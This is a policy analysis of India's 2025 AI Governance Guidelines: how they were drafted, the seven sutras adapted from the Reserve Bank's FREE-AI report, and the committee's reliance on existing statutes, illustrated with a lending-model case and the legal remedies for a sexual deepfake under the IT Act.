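# India's AI Governance Guidelines and Their Seven Sutras

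## How the guidelines were written and what they contain

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), India's lead ministry for AI, issued the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. The guidelines cover the development and use of artificial intelligence in India. They open with seven principles, called sutras after the Sanskrit word for a short guiding statement. Most of the rest consists of recommendations to ministries, regulators and companies. The guidelines are not legally binding and give regulators no new powers.

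The guidelines do not bind the government either. A week after their release, Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer who helped to write them, explained in *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation* (2025) that they are a committee's recommendations and that the government must decide which to carry out. Sharma (2025), in *AI regulatory roadmap unveiled*, likewise described a report that a panel had submitted to the ministry, and the phrase "the Committee recommends" appears throughout MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines*. The document contains hardly any promises by the government, but it has more standing than an ordinary expert report because the ministry launched it as a national framework, with a preface by the government's Principal Scientific Adviser and a foreword by the ministry's top civil servant.

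MeitY published the guidelines under the IndiaAI Mission, the central government programme that funds AI development and safety work. *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), by the US-India business group USISPF, lists the Mission's seven pillars: computing capacity, an innovation centre, a datasets platform, application development, skills, startup finance, and "Safe & Trusted AI". The Mission also includes the IndiaAI Safety Institute (AISI), which does research and testing and drafts standards.

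The binding rules are in existing statutes that Parliament did not write with AI in mind. The oldest of the digital ones is the Information Technology Act, 2000 (IT Act). Section 66D punishes cheating by impersonation through a computer. Section 79 protects an "intermediary", on certain conditions, from liability for other people's unlawful content. An intermediary is anyone who stores, transmits or provides a service for another person's electronic records. The IT Rules of 2021 add duties of care for online platforms, and the government amended them in 2026 to deal with AI-generated content. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (DPDP Act) makes consent central to the use of personal data and provides for a Data Protection Board, but it still had no implementing rules when the guidelines were finished. MeitY also lists the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, the criminal code of 2023, whose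 provisions on forgery and defamation can apply to deepfakes, and the Consumer Protection Act, 2019, which covers misleading claims about AI products.

### Two years of drafting

India had no settled position on AI when work on the guidelines began. In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. Around the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a proposed Digital India Act to replace the IT Act, and the blueprint included the "regulation of high-risk AI systems" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

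Late in 2023 the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser formed an advisory group to develop an India-specific regulatory framework for AI. The Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, chaired the group, and the relevant ministries sent representatives. A subcommittee on "AI Governance and Guidelines Development" did the drafting. Independent Directors Databank (2025) dates the subcommittee to 9 November 2023. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, headed it and later chaired the committee that wrote the final text.

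Well before the subcommittee published anything, the ministry took a much stricter approach. On 1 March 2024 it issued an advisory telling online platforms to obtain "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering users any AI model that was unreliable or still under test (quoted in LatestLY's *Seek Nod Before Launching AI Models in India*). It also asked for labels and a consent pop-up warning that such systems can be wrong, and for metadata that would let investigators trace AI-generated content. The advisory followed an answer that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to a journalist's question about the prime minister, with national elections approaching, according to Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024).

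IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* points out that advisories are not binding rules in Indian law. But this one invoked the binding due-diligence duties in the IT Rules, and startup founders took it seriously. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India". On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that no longer called for permission (IPRMENTLAW, 2024).

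*India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) treats the withdrawal as evidence of agility, while the Carnegie Endowment saw a government swinging between hands-off and interventionist positions and causing some confusion. The two readings are compatible, because the ministry corrected itself within a fortnight but had announced a permission requirement for AI models with no statute behind it. Whether or not the drafters had the episode in mind, the final guidelines ask regulators to avoid "mandatory approvals" and "licensing conditions" unless they are necessary, a standard the first March advisory would have had trouble meeting.

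In early January 2025, MeitY published the subcommittee's draft for public comment. The first deadline was 27 January, according to Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report*; the ministry later extended it to 27 February. The subcommittee proposed eight principles and drew on earlier work by the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies), NITI Aayog (the government's policy think tank) and NASSCOM (the software industry body), according to Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025). It also recommended a permanent committee to coordinate the ministries, a Technical Secretariat inside MeitY to advise that committee, a database of AI incidents, and voluntary industry commitments on transparency.

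The draft was less settled on method. Sridhar (2025), in *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, counted at least three regulatory approaches in it. The first was to apply principles at each stage of a system's life. The second was "techno-legal", which meant building legal requirements into a system's design so that the technology enforces them. The third was to regulate either entities (a developer needs a licence) or activities (the rules depend on the sector where someone uses the system), and the subcommittee preferred to start with activities. Sridhar doubted that these approaches were compatible and feared that relying on voluntary commitments would weaken all of them.

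MeitY counted more than 2,500 submissions to the consultation, from government bodies, universities, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals. The press also reported a figure of 650 inputs, perhaps because the two figures cover different things. One published response came from the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation. It objected that an incident database records harm only after it has happened, and asked for prior risk assessment, audits, means of redress for individuals, and a database that researchers and civil society could use. The final text recommends audits, grievance channels and incident reports from individuals. The Centre also noted that the ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, had said in January 2025, before the consultation was properly under way, that there was no hurry over the Digital India Act or a framework for AI.

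In July 2025 MeitY formed a new drafting committee to go through the responses and write the final version. Abhishek Singh, the ministry official who runs the IndiaAI Mission, said the second committee was formed because AI was evolving rapidly and the inputs needed review, according to the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025). Ravindran chaired the new committee. Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of iSPIRT, a think tank for the software product industry, also stayed on from the old subcommittee. Singh and Matthan joined them, along with the policy researcher Amlan Mohanty and Kalika Bali, a Microsoft researcher who also advises the Mission. The other four members were officials from MeitY, the Mission and the telecoms department. None of the eleven is listed as affiliated with a consumer or digital-rights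 group.

The guidelines include the committee members' own ideas, as the footnotes show. The committee cites a paper by Mohanty for voluntary measures, an essay by Matthan and a set of answers from iSPIRT for the techno-legal approach, and work by Ravindran and by Avinash Agarwal, the member from the telecoms department, for incident reporting. This is fairly normal for an expert committee, but it means the citations on these points are not fully independent support for the committee's views.

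### What changed after the January draft

At the launch, Ravindran said the document was called guidelines, "not AI regulation or anything like that", because the committee did not want people to see "something that throttles AI adoption in India". *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), LexisNexis's repost of a report in The Hindu, quotes this remark and describes the final text as a significantly changed revision of the January draft. According to the report, the draft emphasised minimising risk, while the final version promotes innovation with guardrails and drops much of the OECD and NITI Aayog material.

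The drafting committee replaced the eight principles with seven adapted from the FREE-AI report on AI in finance, which a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, had published in August 2025, a month after the drafting committee was formed. According to Sridhar, the subcommittee had repeatedly named minimising harm as the "core focus" of regulation, but the drafting committee's third sutra, Innovation over Restraint, ranks responsible innovation above caution where other things are equal. "Do no harm" had been part of one of the January principles and is not the name of any sutra, although Sood still described it as the spirit of the whole framework when unveiling the guidelines.

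The instruments changed far less. The January draft and the November text both include coordination across ministries, an incident database, voluntary commitments and techno-legal tools, and the proposed coordinating committee and its secretariat reappear under new names. The January draft already favored existing laws over new ones, and USISPF described it as light-touch. The committee did reverse the order of aims, which matters mostly when a regulator has to choose between allowing a doubtful use of AI and holding it back.

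### The four parts of the text

The final document is 66 pages long (Sinha, 2025, *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*). Part 1 sets out the seven sutras: Trust is the Foundation; People First; Innovation over Restraint; Fairness and Equity; Accountability; Understandable by Design; and Safety, Resilience and Sustainability. They apply to every sector and every kind of AI.

Part 2 groups the recommendations under six headings, which MeitY calls pillars. The first two, infrastructure and capacity building, concern the supply of AI. The committee wants wider access to data and computing power, AI services built on India's digital public infrastructure (shared state-backed systems such as Aadhaar for identity and UPI for payments), and training for officials, police and the public.

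Under policy and regulation, the committee finds that no separate AI law is needed "at this stage". It also wants an urgent review of existing statutes for gaps, and amendments to the IT Act to settle how the law classifies AI systems and who is liable for them. It favours letting developers mine text and data for training, with protection for copyright holders, but leaves the details to another government committee.

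The risk mitigation pillar begins with six kinds of risk:

- malicious use, such as deepfakes and the poisoning of training data
- bias and discrimination
- failures of transparency
- systemic risks, such as market concentration
- loss of control over AI systems
- threats to national security

The committee does not rank the risks itself, but asks for an Indian framework that would classify them on evidence of actual harm. A national incident database would supply the evidence, and organisations could report to it without fear of penalties. Until these are in place, the committee would rely mainly on voluntary measures and techno-legal tools.

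Under the fifth pillar, accountability, the guidelines propose graded liability, meaning that an actor's responsibility should depend on its function, the level of risk and the care it took. Under the sixth, institutions, they propose an inter-ministerial AI Governance Group advised by an expert committee, and leave enforcement to sectoral regulators such as the Reserve Bank.

Some recommendations in Part 2 use mandatory language, such as those to "mandate" grievance mechanisms, "impose" obligations in proportion to risk, and "require" human oversight in sensitive sectors. The text does not name the legal power a regulator would use for each. Making them binding would take either a basis in existing law or new rules.

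Part 3 is the action plan, which sorts twenty tasks into three stages.

| Stage | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| Short term | Set up the governance group and its expert committee; develop risk frameworks for India; analyse legal gaps and suggest amendments; adopt voluntary frameworks; publish a master circular of the laws that apply to AI; develop liability rules; prepare the incident database; widen access to data and computing power |
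| Medium term | Publish common standards; put the incident database into operation; amend laws where gaps remain; pilot regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new systems under supervision with some legal immunity; support the integration of AI with digital public infrastructure |
| Long term | Keep the framework under review; adopt new laws for emerging risks and capabilities; expand diplomacy and work on standards; scan for future risks |

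More than half of the tasks fall in the short term, but none of the stages has a date, so the plan alone can't show whether a task is late. The closest thing to a deadline is in the passage on accountability, which says that MeitY "may publish a schedule" for compliance with voluntary measures within nine to twelve months. Counted from the release, that window ran from August to November 2026. The committee left room for legislation but put it last, with amendments in the second stage and new laws in the third.

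Part 4 is a short list of practical advice. Companies should obey Indian law and be able to show that they do, adopt voluntary standards, open a channel for complaints, publish transparency reports and look into techno-legal tools. Regulators should concentrate on real and present harm or threats to life and livelihood, and choose the least burdensome instrument that works. Six annexures follow, including a survey of AI policy in thirteen jurisdictions and a table that matches particular harms to Indian statutes.

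### The explainer of February 2026

On 15 February 2026, a few days before India hosted the AI Impact Summit, an international meeting in New Delhi, the government's press office published a summary, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). The summary covers the guidelines released in November 2025. Its reference list links to the November text, and the seven sutras, six pillars and three stages are the same in both. However, it described the guidelines as "releasing in AI Impact Summit 2026", and some press reports then took them for a new document.

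The explainer differs from the guidelines because it updates and paraphrases them. It gives later figures for the Mission and adds the 2026 amendment to the IT Rules, which was a separate draft, still open for comment, when the guidelines came out in November. It also lists the AISI among the new institutions that the guidelines recommend, but the guidelines describe it as "recently established" and recommend only that the government give it adequate resources.

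## The seven sutras and the case for principles over detailed rules

MeitY's drafting committee took the names of all seven sutras, and several of their sentences, from the Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025). The Reserve Bank had announced the FREE-AI committee in December 2024 to work out how banks and other financial firms could use AI responsibly. Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at IIT Bombay, chaired it. Four of its eight members (Ravindran, Ghosh, Singh and Matthan) also sat on the drafting committee. The drafting committee changed some of the wording to suit every sector, and in several places it turned a firm duty on banks into a conditional one for everybody.

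### What each sutra asks

"Trust is the Foundation" has the widest audience of the seven sutras. The drafting committee wants trust in the technology, in the organisations that build AI tools, in the bodies that supervise them, and in users to behave responsibly. It argues that without trust, India will not get the benefits of AI at scale. The Reserve Bank's committee, writing about a sector that looks after people's money, had called trust "non-negotiable". MeitY's version drops that line and treats trust mainly as a condition for adoption. The sutra is stated without qualification, but it contains nothing a regulator could check.

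Under the People First sutra, designers and deployers should build and use AI in ways that "empower individuals", and humans should have final control "as far as possible". The guidelines' later discussion of high-speed algorithmic trading helps explain that qualification. A person cannot react in time, so the committee suggests circuit breakers and other automatic limits instead. Under the Reserve Bank's version, which had no such qualification, people should also be able to override AI systems and know when they are dealing with one. MeitY's committee moved the power to override into its recommendations on loss of control and left disclosure to citizens out of the sutra.

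Under Innovation over Restraint, rule-makers should write frameworks that "actively encourage adoption" of AI, because it serves national goals such as development and competitiveness. Innovators should act responsibly and aim for the most overall benefit while reducing potential harm. The drafting committee copied the sutra's final sentence word for word from the Reserve Bank's report: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." The sentences before it differ slightly. The Reserve Bank's committee called for actively encouraging responsible innovation "aligned with societal values", while MeitY's committee calls for actively encouraging adoption in general.

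The Fairness and Equity sutra has the firmest wording, with no "as far as possible" to qualify it. Designers and testers should ensure that outcomes are fair and unbiased and "do not discriminate against anyone", including people from marginalised communities. But MeitY's glossary defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment" of people or groups, and fairness as freedom from "harmful" bias or discrimination. Some systematic differences must therefore be acceptable, but the committee does not explain how to identify them. The sutra also calls for using AI to promote inclusive development, whereas the Reserve Bank's version referred to access to financial services for all.

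The accountability sutra changed the most. Under the Reserve Bank committee's version, the institution that deploys an AI system is fully responsible for the system's decisions, however automated it is, and cannot shift the blame to the model. Under MeitY's version, developers and deployers should both "remain visible and accountable", with responsibility divided between them on the same lines as graded liability. The change makes sense because a bank's customers know whom to complain to, while an AI service in other sectors may involve a model developer, a company that adapts the model and another that sells it. But customers of such a service no longer have one party that is clearly responsible for everything.

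Under the sutra "Understandable by Design", AI systems must come with explanations and disclosures for users and regulators. These should cover how the system works, what it means for the user and what outcomes the deployer intends, "to the extent technically feasible". The Reserve Bank's committee had also asked for disclosures, but it was mainly concerned that institutions understand the outcomes of their own systems. MeitY's version gives more people an explanation, but it drops the deployer's duty to understand its own system and adds an exception for systems that nobody can explain. It also doesn't clearly cover the reasons for a single decision, which a rejected applicant would usually want.

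The Safety, Resilience and Sustainability sutra applies mostly to designers and developers. They should build in safeguards to "minimise risks of harm", make systems that detect anomalies and give early warnings, and use resources sparingly. The wording about minimising harm is new; the Reserve Bank's version concentrated on safe operation and resilience to physical, infrastructural and cyber risks. The guidelines don't specify how far to minimise these risks, and the committee only encourages smaller, "lightweight" models.

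MeitY's committee also adopted the principles without most of the measures that supported them in banking. The Reserve Bank's committee attached 26 recommendations to them. Financial firms would need a board-approved AI policy, an inventory of their AI systems, and audits of whether those systems follow the sutras. At least twice a year, they would also red-team medium- and high-risk uses, which means deliberately attacking the systems to find weaknesses. These measures are also only recommendations, but they apply to firms that the Reserve Bank already supervises. MeitY's committee was writing for hospitals, schools, recruiters and app developers as well, many of which have no comparable supervisor.

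The January 2025 draft listed "privacy & security" among its eight principles, according to Independent Directors Databank, but none of the seven sutras mentions privacy, in either the Reserve Bank's version or MeitY's. The guidelines address privacy elsewhere, mainly through the DPDP Act and techno-legal tools, so personal data is still protected. But a regulator who reasons from the sutras alone has no privacy principle to weigh against an innovative use of personal data.

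### "Do No Harm" and the summit's sutras

The phrase "Do No Harm", which Sood used at the launch, is easy to confuse with the seven sutras. The Press Information Bureau called it the "Core Principle" of India's framework in a headline, and SCC Online's *India AI Governance*, a legal news item, wrongly lists it among the sutras. Taken literally, it would be stricter than any of them, because it would forbid a system that harms some people however much it helps others, while under the sutras developers should reduce or minimise harm.

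The other set belongs to the AI Impact Summit of February 2026, which had three sutras: People, Planet and Progress. Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) describes them as principles for global cooperation on AI. The summit also had seven "chakras", which were working groups on subjects such as science, skills and access to computing power. Neither the summit's sutras nor its chakras changed the guidelines.

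### Why the committees chose principles

Both committees were writing for a technology that changes quickly. The Reserve Bank's committee concluded that principles able to "stand the test of time" were at least as important as practical recommendations. Its best evidence is the Reserve Bank's existing rules on digital lending, which require lenders that judge borrowers by age, income or occupation to do so in a way that others can audit. The committee found that this requirement could extend to AI, whereas a rule tied to the scoring methods of its day would have needed rewriting.

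Principles also apply across sectors more easily than detailed rules do. Human control can mean a doctor who reviews a diagnosis, or a circuit breaker on a trading system. Sectors already approach fairness differently. The Indian Council of Medical Research asks for bias audits and independent ethics review, while the Telecommunication Engineering Centre has a voluntary standard for rating the fairness of AI systems. The Reserve Bank's committee cites experts who think a single law for all AI, such as the EU's AI Act, is consistent but less flexible, because it may not suit differences between sectors or later changes in the technology.

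Another reason to prefer principles is the lack of experience with AI. When the Reserve Bank of India surveyed 612 financial institutions between February and May 2025, only 127, about 21%, were using or developing AI, mostly in simple forms. Anyone writing detailed rules then would have had to guess which uses would spread and which would cause harm. Principles let a regulator begin with advice, learn from what happens and make binding rules later. MeitY's committee explicitly lets regulators choose among industry codes, technical standards, advisories and binding rules. In December, the Press Information Bureau (2025) described the guidelines as "principle-based and not prescriptive".

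This is a strong case for broad wording, but a weaker one for relying on principles alone. The lending rule has lasted because its wording is general, and it protects borrowers because the Reserve Bank can enforce it. It equally supports binding rules that avoid naming technologies. A bank also can't work out from the word "fairness" how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Financial firms wanted more than principles too. In a second, more detailed Reserve Bank survey, 85% of respondents saw a need for a regulatory framework, and the follow-up interviews pointed to a need for guidance on issues such as bias and algorithmic transparency.

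### When are other things equal?

The principles also give a regulator no way to decide what to do when two of them conflict. Both committees play the problem down. The Reserve Bank's committee describes the sutras as "reinforcing one another", and MeitY's describes progress and risk mitigation as "seemingly competing but in fact complementary". They often are complementary. For example, a fraud detector that keeps blocking honest customers is bad for both the customers and the business.

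But MeitY's committee accepts elsewhere that aims can conflict. It discusses a techno-legal system for training AI on personal data with built-in privacy protection, notes that this protection can lower a model's performance, and wants the "tradeoffs" examined before the system is adopted. It also describes effective governance as a balance between encouraging innovation and preventing harm, which implies that the two can conflict. The committee calls trust the foundation, but ranking trust first wouldn't help much, because both sides of most disputes can appeal to it.

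The only explicit priority among the sutras is in Innovation over Restraint, which favours innovation "all other things being equal". Read strictly, this is a tie-breaker that applies only when a regulator's options have the same expected benefits and the same expected harms. Such ties hardly ever arise, because the usual reason for holding a system back is that releasing it looks riskier.

It can also be read as setting the burden of proof. A regulator that cannot tell whether a system will cause harm should let it go ahead unless those who want to stop it produce evidence of harm. This reading fits better with the advice to regulators in Part 4, which puts present harm first and discourages approvals and licences. The rule would also matter more, since uncertainty about harm is normal with a new technology. But harms that appear slowly, or that nobody measures, would count for less. The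 committee does not choose between the two readings. The condition is also easy to omit. The February explainer of the MeitY guidelines includes it in the body, but the list of key takeaways has only "innovation over restraint".

The meaning of "responsible" is just as uncertain. If innovation counts as responsible only when it satisfies the other six sutras, the priority applies only after someone has settled every conflict with them, when it is no longer needed. If it is enough to aim for the most "overall benefit while reducing potential harm", as the sutra has it, the priority could favour a system that is good for most people and bad for a few, because total benefit can rise while some people lose. That would conflict with the fairness sutra, which protects "anyone".

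The committee probably had something in between in mind, such as innovation with reasonable testing and safeguards, but it did not specify what level is reasonable. It is unclear whether a compulsory bias test before launch would count as responsible innovation or as restraint. In its December statement, the Press Information Bureau suggested a fairly high bar, saying that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". But the guidelines are not binding, so they cannot prohibit anything, and their text says only that high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance "may require additional safeguards".

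### A lender's credit model

A hypothetical case shows how much this leaves open. Suppose 10,000 people who have never borrowed apply to a lender, and 2,000 of them belong to one community. The lender's old method relies on credit histories, so it approves only 5% of the applicants. A new AI model also uses utility payments, phone use and online shopping, the kinds of data that the Reserve Bank's committee hopes will bring such people into the formal financial system.

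| Applicants | Number | Approved by the old method | Approved by the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One community | 2,000 | 100 (5%) | 300 (15%) |
| Everyone else | 8,000 | 400 (5%) | 2,400 (30%) |

Members of the community get three times as many loans as before, but the model rejects 85% of those who apply, compared with 70% of other applicants. The lender cannot explain the gap. The gap may reflect a real difference in the ability to repay, or the model may be using something like location or shopping habits as a stand-in for community.

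Innovation over Restraint favours a launch, since 2,200 more people would get loans. The case under Fairness and Equity is mixed, because the model promotes the inclusion that the sutra calls for but may also discriminate, which the sutra rules out. The community is better off than under the old method but worse off than other applicants. MeitY's committee does not say which comparison matters or choose a measure of fairness. The model would fail a test that required equal approval rates, but it might pass one that compared only applicants who were equally likely to repay. The second test is hard to run, because a lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

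Understandable by Design seems to count against the model, but the lender could cite the phrase "to the extent technically feasible" and argue that nobody can explain a model of this kind. A regulator could answer that a simpler model would be explainable, even if it reached fewer people. The wording does not make clear whether feasibility refers to the model the lender chose or to the ones it could have chosen. A lender that cannot explain its model may also have made little effort to do so. Of the 127 institutions with AI in the Reserve Bank's survey, only 15% reported using interpretation tools, which estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. About 35% checked for bias and fairness, but only during development.

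The other sutras help less with the decision. People First suggests that a loan officer should review the rejections, but the officer has little to review if the model gives no reasons. Accountability helps to identify who is responsible for the result, perhaps both the lender and the model's developer, but not whether they should launch. The safety sutra supports monitoring the gap after a launch, though its aim of minimising harm could also support a delay. Launching the model might build trust by widening access to credit, or destroy it through unexplained rejections. No sutra mentions privacy, even though the case involves applicants' phone records. The lender could use the text to defend launching the model, launching it with human review, delaying it until someone explains the gap, or switching to a simpler one.

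The Reserve Bank's committee gets closer to an answer in its detailed recommendations. It wants regulators to lower compliance demands for AI lending that reaches excluded people, such as loans under 100,000 rupees, provided lenders can explain decisions well enough to rule out both direct and indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a factor that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage, so a lender with an unexplained gap between communities would fail this condition. The committee also classes credit decisions as high-risk and wants detailed audits and human oversight for them, which are expensive for small loans and in some tension with lower compliance demands. Still, if the Reserve Bank adopts the condition on explanations, supervisors will have something definite to enforce. A recruiter that screened job applicants with a similar model would have the same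 seven sutras and some anti-discrimination statutes to go by, but no sectoral regulator like the Reserve Bank to add such a condition.

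## The case for using existing laws instead of an AI act

The drafting committee argues that India does not need a separate AI law because existing statutes, such as those that forbid recruiters to discriminate, already prohibit much of the harm that people can do with AI. It says Parliament can close the remaining gaps by amending particular laws.

### The committee's argument

MeitY says India's general approach is to govern the applications of AI through sectoral regulators and "not to regulate the underlying technology itself". The same language model can draft a sales email or advise a patient about a drug, so a rule for the model would have to treat both uses alike or anticipate every use. A health regulator can concentrate on the medical use.

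This reasoning is weaker for risks that come from the model itself, such as loss of control. A widely used model that behaves unpredictably could do so in banks, hospitals and power grids at the same time, and each regulator would be responsible only for its own sector.

The committee argues that existing laws can deal with "many of the risks". The ministry made a similar point about the IT Act in written evidence to Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, which published it in *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). The ministry called the Act "technology neutral" because it does not distinguish computers that run AI from other computers. A fraudster who poses as someone's son to get money commits the same offence with a cloned voice as with a fake email. The IT Rules did not distinguish AI-generated content from other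 content either, until the 2026 amendment.

Sectoral regulators can also make binding AI rules under their existing powers. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the stock market regulator, has amended its regulations to make a firm that uses AI solely responsible for the output, whether the firm built or bought the tool and regardless of how much it uses it. CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, requires organisations to report incidents within six hours and keep logs for 180 days, and these duties extend to AI systems.

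Other sectors have much less. Medical AI, for example, has ethical guidelines, and telecoms has a voluntary standard on fairness. The committee cites "constraints on regulatory capacity" and the lack of a lead regulator for emerging technologies as reasons for better coordination, but both also make it harder to rely on sectoral regulators.

Where existing laws fall short, the committee prefers targeted amendments, for example to the IT Act and copyright law. If people still lack protection, it would consider new rights, such as a right to move personal data between services. It therefore concludes that a separate AI law "is not needed given the current assessment of risks".

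The committee limited that conclusion to "this stage" and kept new laws as a long-term step. By October 2026, the responsible minister was saying that AI's risks now call for a law. The committee did not say how serious the risks would have to become to justify one, or who would decide.

The committee also reached its conclusion before anyone had done the legal review it called urgent. It claimed only that existing laws could address "many of the risks," and without the review nobody could know how many gaps there were or whether amendments would be enough. The committee would presumably answer that a government should know what its laws lack before it writes a new one. That is a good reason to wait for the review, but it doesn't show that the review will find only small gaps.

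The committee's further condition is "timely and consistent enforcement". Enforcement matters more under its approach than under one with approvals or licences, because regulators would mostly act after a violation. The Reserve Bank's committee on AI in finance had asked for tolerance of first-time or one-off errors. MeitY's committee leaves enforcement strategy to each regulator but insists that the rule of law is "paramount". The law firm AZB & Partners, in *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025), reads this as a departure from the Reserve Bank committee's leniency, though MeitY's committee also wants enforcement to leave space for responsible innovation.

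### Harms and the laws that may apply

An annexure to the guidelines matches seven harms with statutes. It omits who enforces each statute, so the last column below draws on the committee's separate list of laws and the statutes themselves.

| Harm | Main statutes | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated sexual video of a child | IT Act; Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita; Protection of Children from Sexual Offences Act, 2012 | Police and criminal courts |
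| Impersonation with a deepfake | Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita; IT Act | Police and criminal courts |
| Training a model on personal data without consent | DPDP Act; IT Act | Data Protection Board; adjudicating officers under the IT Act |
| Misleading advertisements for an AI service | Consumer Protection Act, 2019 | Central Consumer Protection Authority |
| Unauthorised use of copyright material in AI-generated content | Copyright Act, 1957 | Mainly the courts, when the owner sues |
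| Manipulating the securities market with AI | SEBI Act, 1992; Banking Regulation Act, 1949 | SEBI; Reserve Bank |
| Discrimination by an AI recruitment tool | Four statutes on disability, transgender people, wages, and Scheduled Castes and Tribes | Disability commissioners, labour authorities or police, depending on the statute |

The committee calls the list illustrative. Most of the entries describe familiar kinds of wrongdoing that now involve AI, such as false advertising of an AI service, which is no harder to recognise than false advertising of any other product. The committee's argument for using existing laws is most convincing in these cases.

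The entry on recruitment is weaker. The four statutes protect particular groups, so an applicant rejected by a model because of religion or home region would have no obvious remedy under them. Even applicants in a protected group would first have to find out that the model had treated their group differently. The annexure also has no entry for loss of control or market concentration, although the committee includes both among the main risks of AI.

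### A sexual deepfake of a private person

Deepfakes are the committee's main example of a harm that existing law covers. Suppose a man copies a photograph of a former colleague from her social media page. He uses an online AI tool to make a sexually explicit video with her face, and posts it on a platform with more than five million registered users in India. She is an adult and not a public figure.

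The clearest charge against him is under section 67A of the IT Act, which punishes anyone who publishes or transmits sexually explicit material electronically. A first conviction carries up to five years in prison and a fine. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that viewers believed the video, and his use of AI makes no difference. If the material were obscene but not sexually explicit, section 67 would apply instead, with a lower maximum sentence.

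The Home Ministry told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that the government was actively using the IT Act against deepfake pornography, and it listed several other sections of the Act. Some of these fit the case less well. Section 66E punishes publishing an image of a person's "private area" without consent, but the body in a deepfake is not the victim's, so a defence lawyer could argue that the section does not apply. Section 66D punishes cheating by impersonation, so it would cover the man if he used the video to pose as her and trick someone out of money, but probably not if he only posted it.

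The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's criminal code, adds several possible charges. Section 294 covers circulating obscene material, section 356 covers defamation, and section 336 covers forgery, including forgery of electronic records. MeitY's annexure cites only the first two subsections of section 336, but the fourth, on forgery meant to harm someone's reputation, fits these facts better. A label saying that the video was fake would weaken the forgery and defamation charges but would not affect the charge under section 67A.

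Most of these offences depend on what he does with the video. If he makes it and keeps it to himself, section 67A of the IT Act does not apply, because he has not published or transmitted anything. Section 67B is stricter and also punishes creating such material when it depicts children. People who forward the video can face the same charge under section 67A as the man who made it.

The platform, by contrast, has immunity under section 79, known as safe harbour, for what its users post. Under the IT Rules as MeitY described them to the parliamentary committee, it has 24 hours to remove the video once the woman complains to its grievance officer. This deadline expressly covers "artificially morphed" images, and the 2026 amendment introduced shorter deadlines for deepfakes. If the platform refuses or doesn't respond in time, she can appeal online to a Grievance Appellate Committee set up by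 the government. Investigators can also demand information that helps identify the man, which the platform must supply within 72 hours.

A platform of this size must also use technology to look for copies of material it has already removed. But the duty covers only "exactly identical" copies, so a cropped or re-edited version could escape it.

If the platform ignores these duties, rule 7 of the IT Rules removes its safe harbour. The company could then no longer rely on section 79 in its defence, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the company had itself committed an offence.

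So the woman has a strong case against the man, if the police can find him, and a procedure for getting the video taken down. The DPDP Act may not help her, because it doesn't cover personal data that people have made public themselves. Her case against the company that runs the AI tool is the least certain. Its system generated the video, but the company did not choose her as a victim or post it.

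### Is an AI company an intermediary?

The answer depends partly on the IT Act's definition of an intermediary, which predates generative AI and covers anyone who provides "any service with respect to" another person's electronic record. The drafting committee notes that this includes telecoms companies, search engines and cyber cafes. The *Rules and Regulations Review* from PRS Legislative Research, an Indian organisation that follows Parliament, dates intermediaries' exemption from liability to a 2008 amendment. These companies mostly carry, store or help people find what others have produced.

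An AI company could argue that it belongs in the same category because the user sends it a prompt, which is an electronic record, and the company provides a service with respect to that record. AZB & Partners thinks this argument fails for most AI developers, because they do not handle a record on another person's behalf. Their systems generate new outputs from prompts, or even autonomously. The drafting committee does not take a side, but says the law needs to be clearer.

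Even if a court accepted the company as an intermediary, safe harbour would not be automatic. Section 79, as reproduced in UNODC's database entry *Exemption from liability of intermediary in certain cases*, limits the immunity to "third party information, data, or communication link". The company would therefore have to show that the video was the user's information and not its own. In the deepfake case, the user supplied one photograph and perhaps a sentence of instructions, and the model produced everything else.

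To qualify for immunity, the company would also have to meet the conditions in section 79(2), which appear in the Centre for Internet and Society's *Section 79 of the Information Technology Act*. Unless it only provides access to a communication system, an intermediary must not initiate the transmission, select its receiver, or "select or modify the information" it contains. Every intermediary must observe due diligence.

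An image generator is clearly more than a communication system, because its model determines every pixel. The company that owns it can say that it neither initiates the transmission nor selects the receiver, since the user starts the exchange and receives the result, but it would be hard to argue that it does not select or modify the information. The drafting committee also thinks that the immunity would not apply to many systems that generate or modify content. A court might be more generous to a tool that only corrects the spelling in a user's own text, although that is also literally a modification.

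This uncertainty can hurt victims as well as companies. Only intermediaries have to follow the IT Rules on removal deadlines, grievance officers and appeals. If the company behind the image tool is not an intermediary, it has no safe harbour but also none of these duties. The woman then could not use the rules to make it delete its copy of the video or refuse further requests that use her face. She would need another law, and a prosecutor would have to show that generating a video for one user amounts to publishing or transmitting it, or that the company knowingly helped him.

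Many companies also have more than one role. A social network with a built-in image generator is an intermediary for the photographs its users upload, but perhaps not for the images its own system makes. A developer that releases a model for others to download may never receive the prompt or the output.

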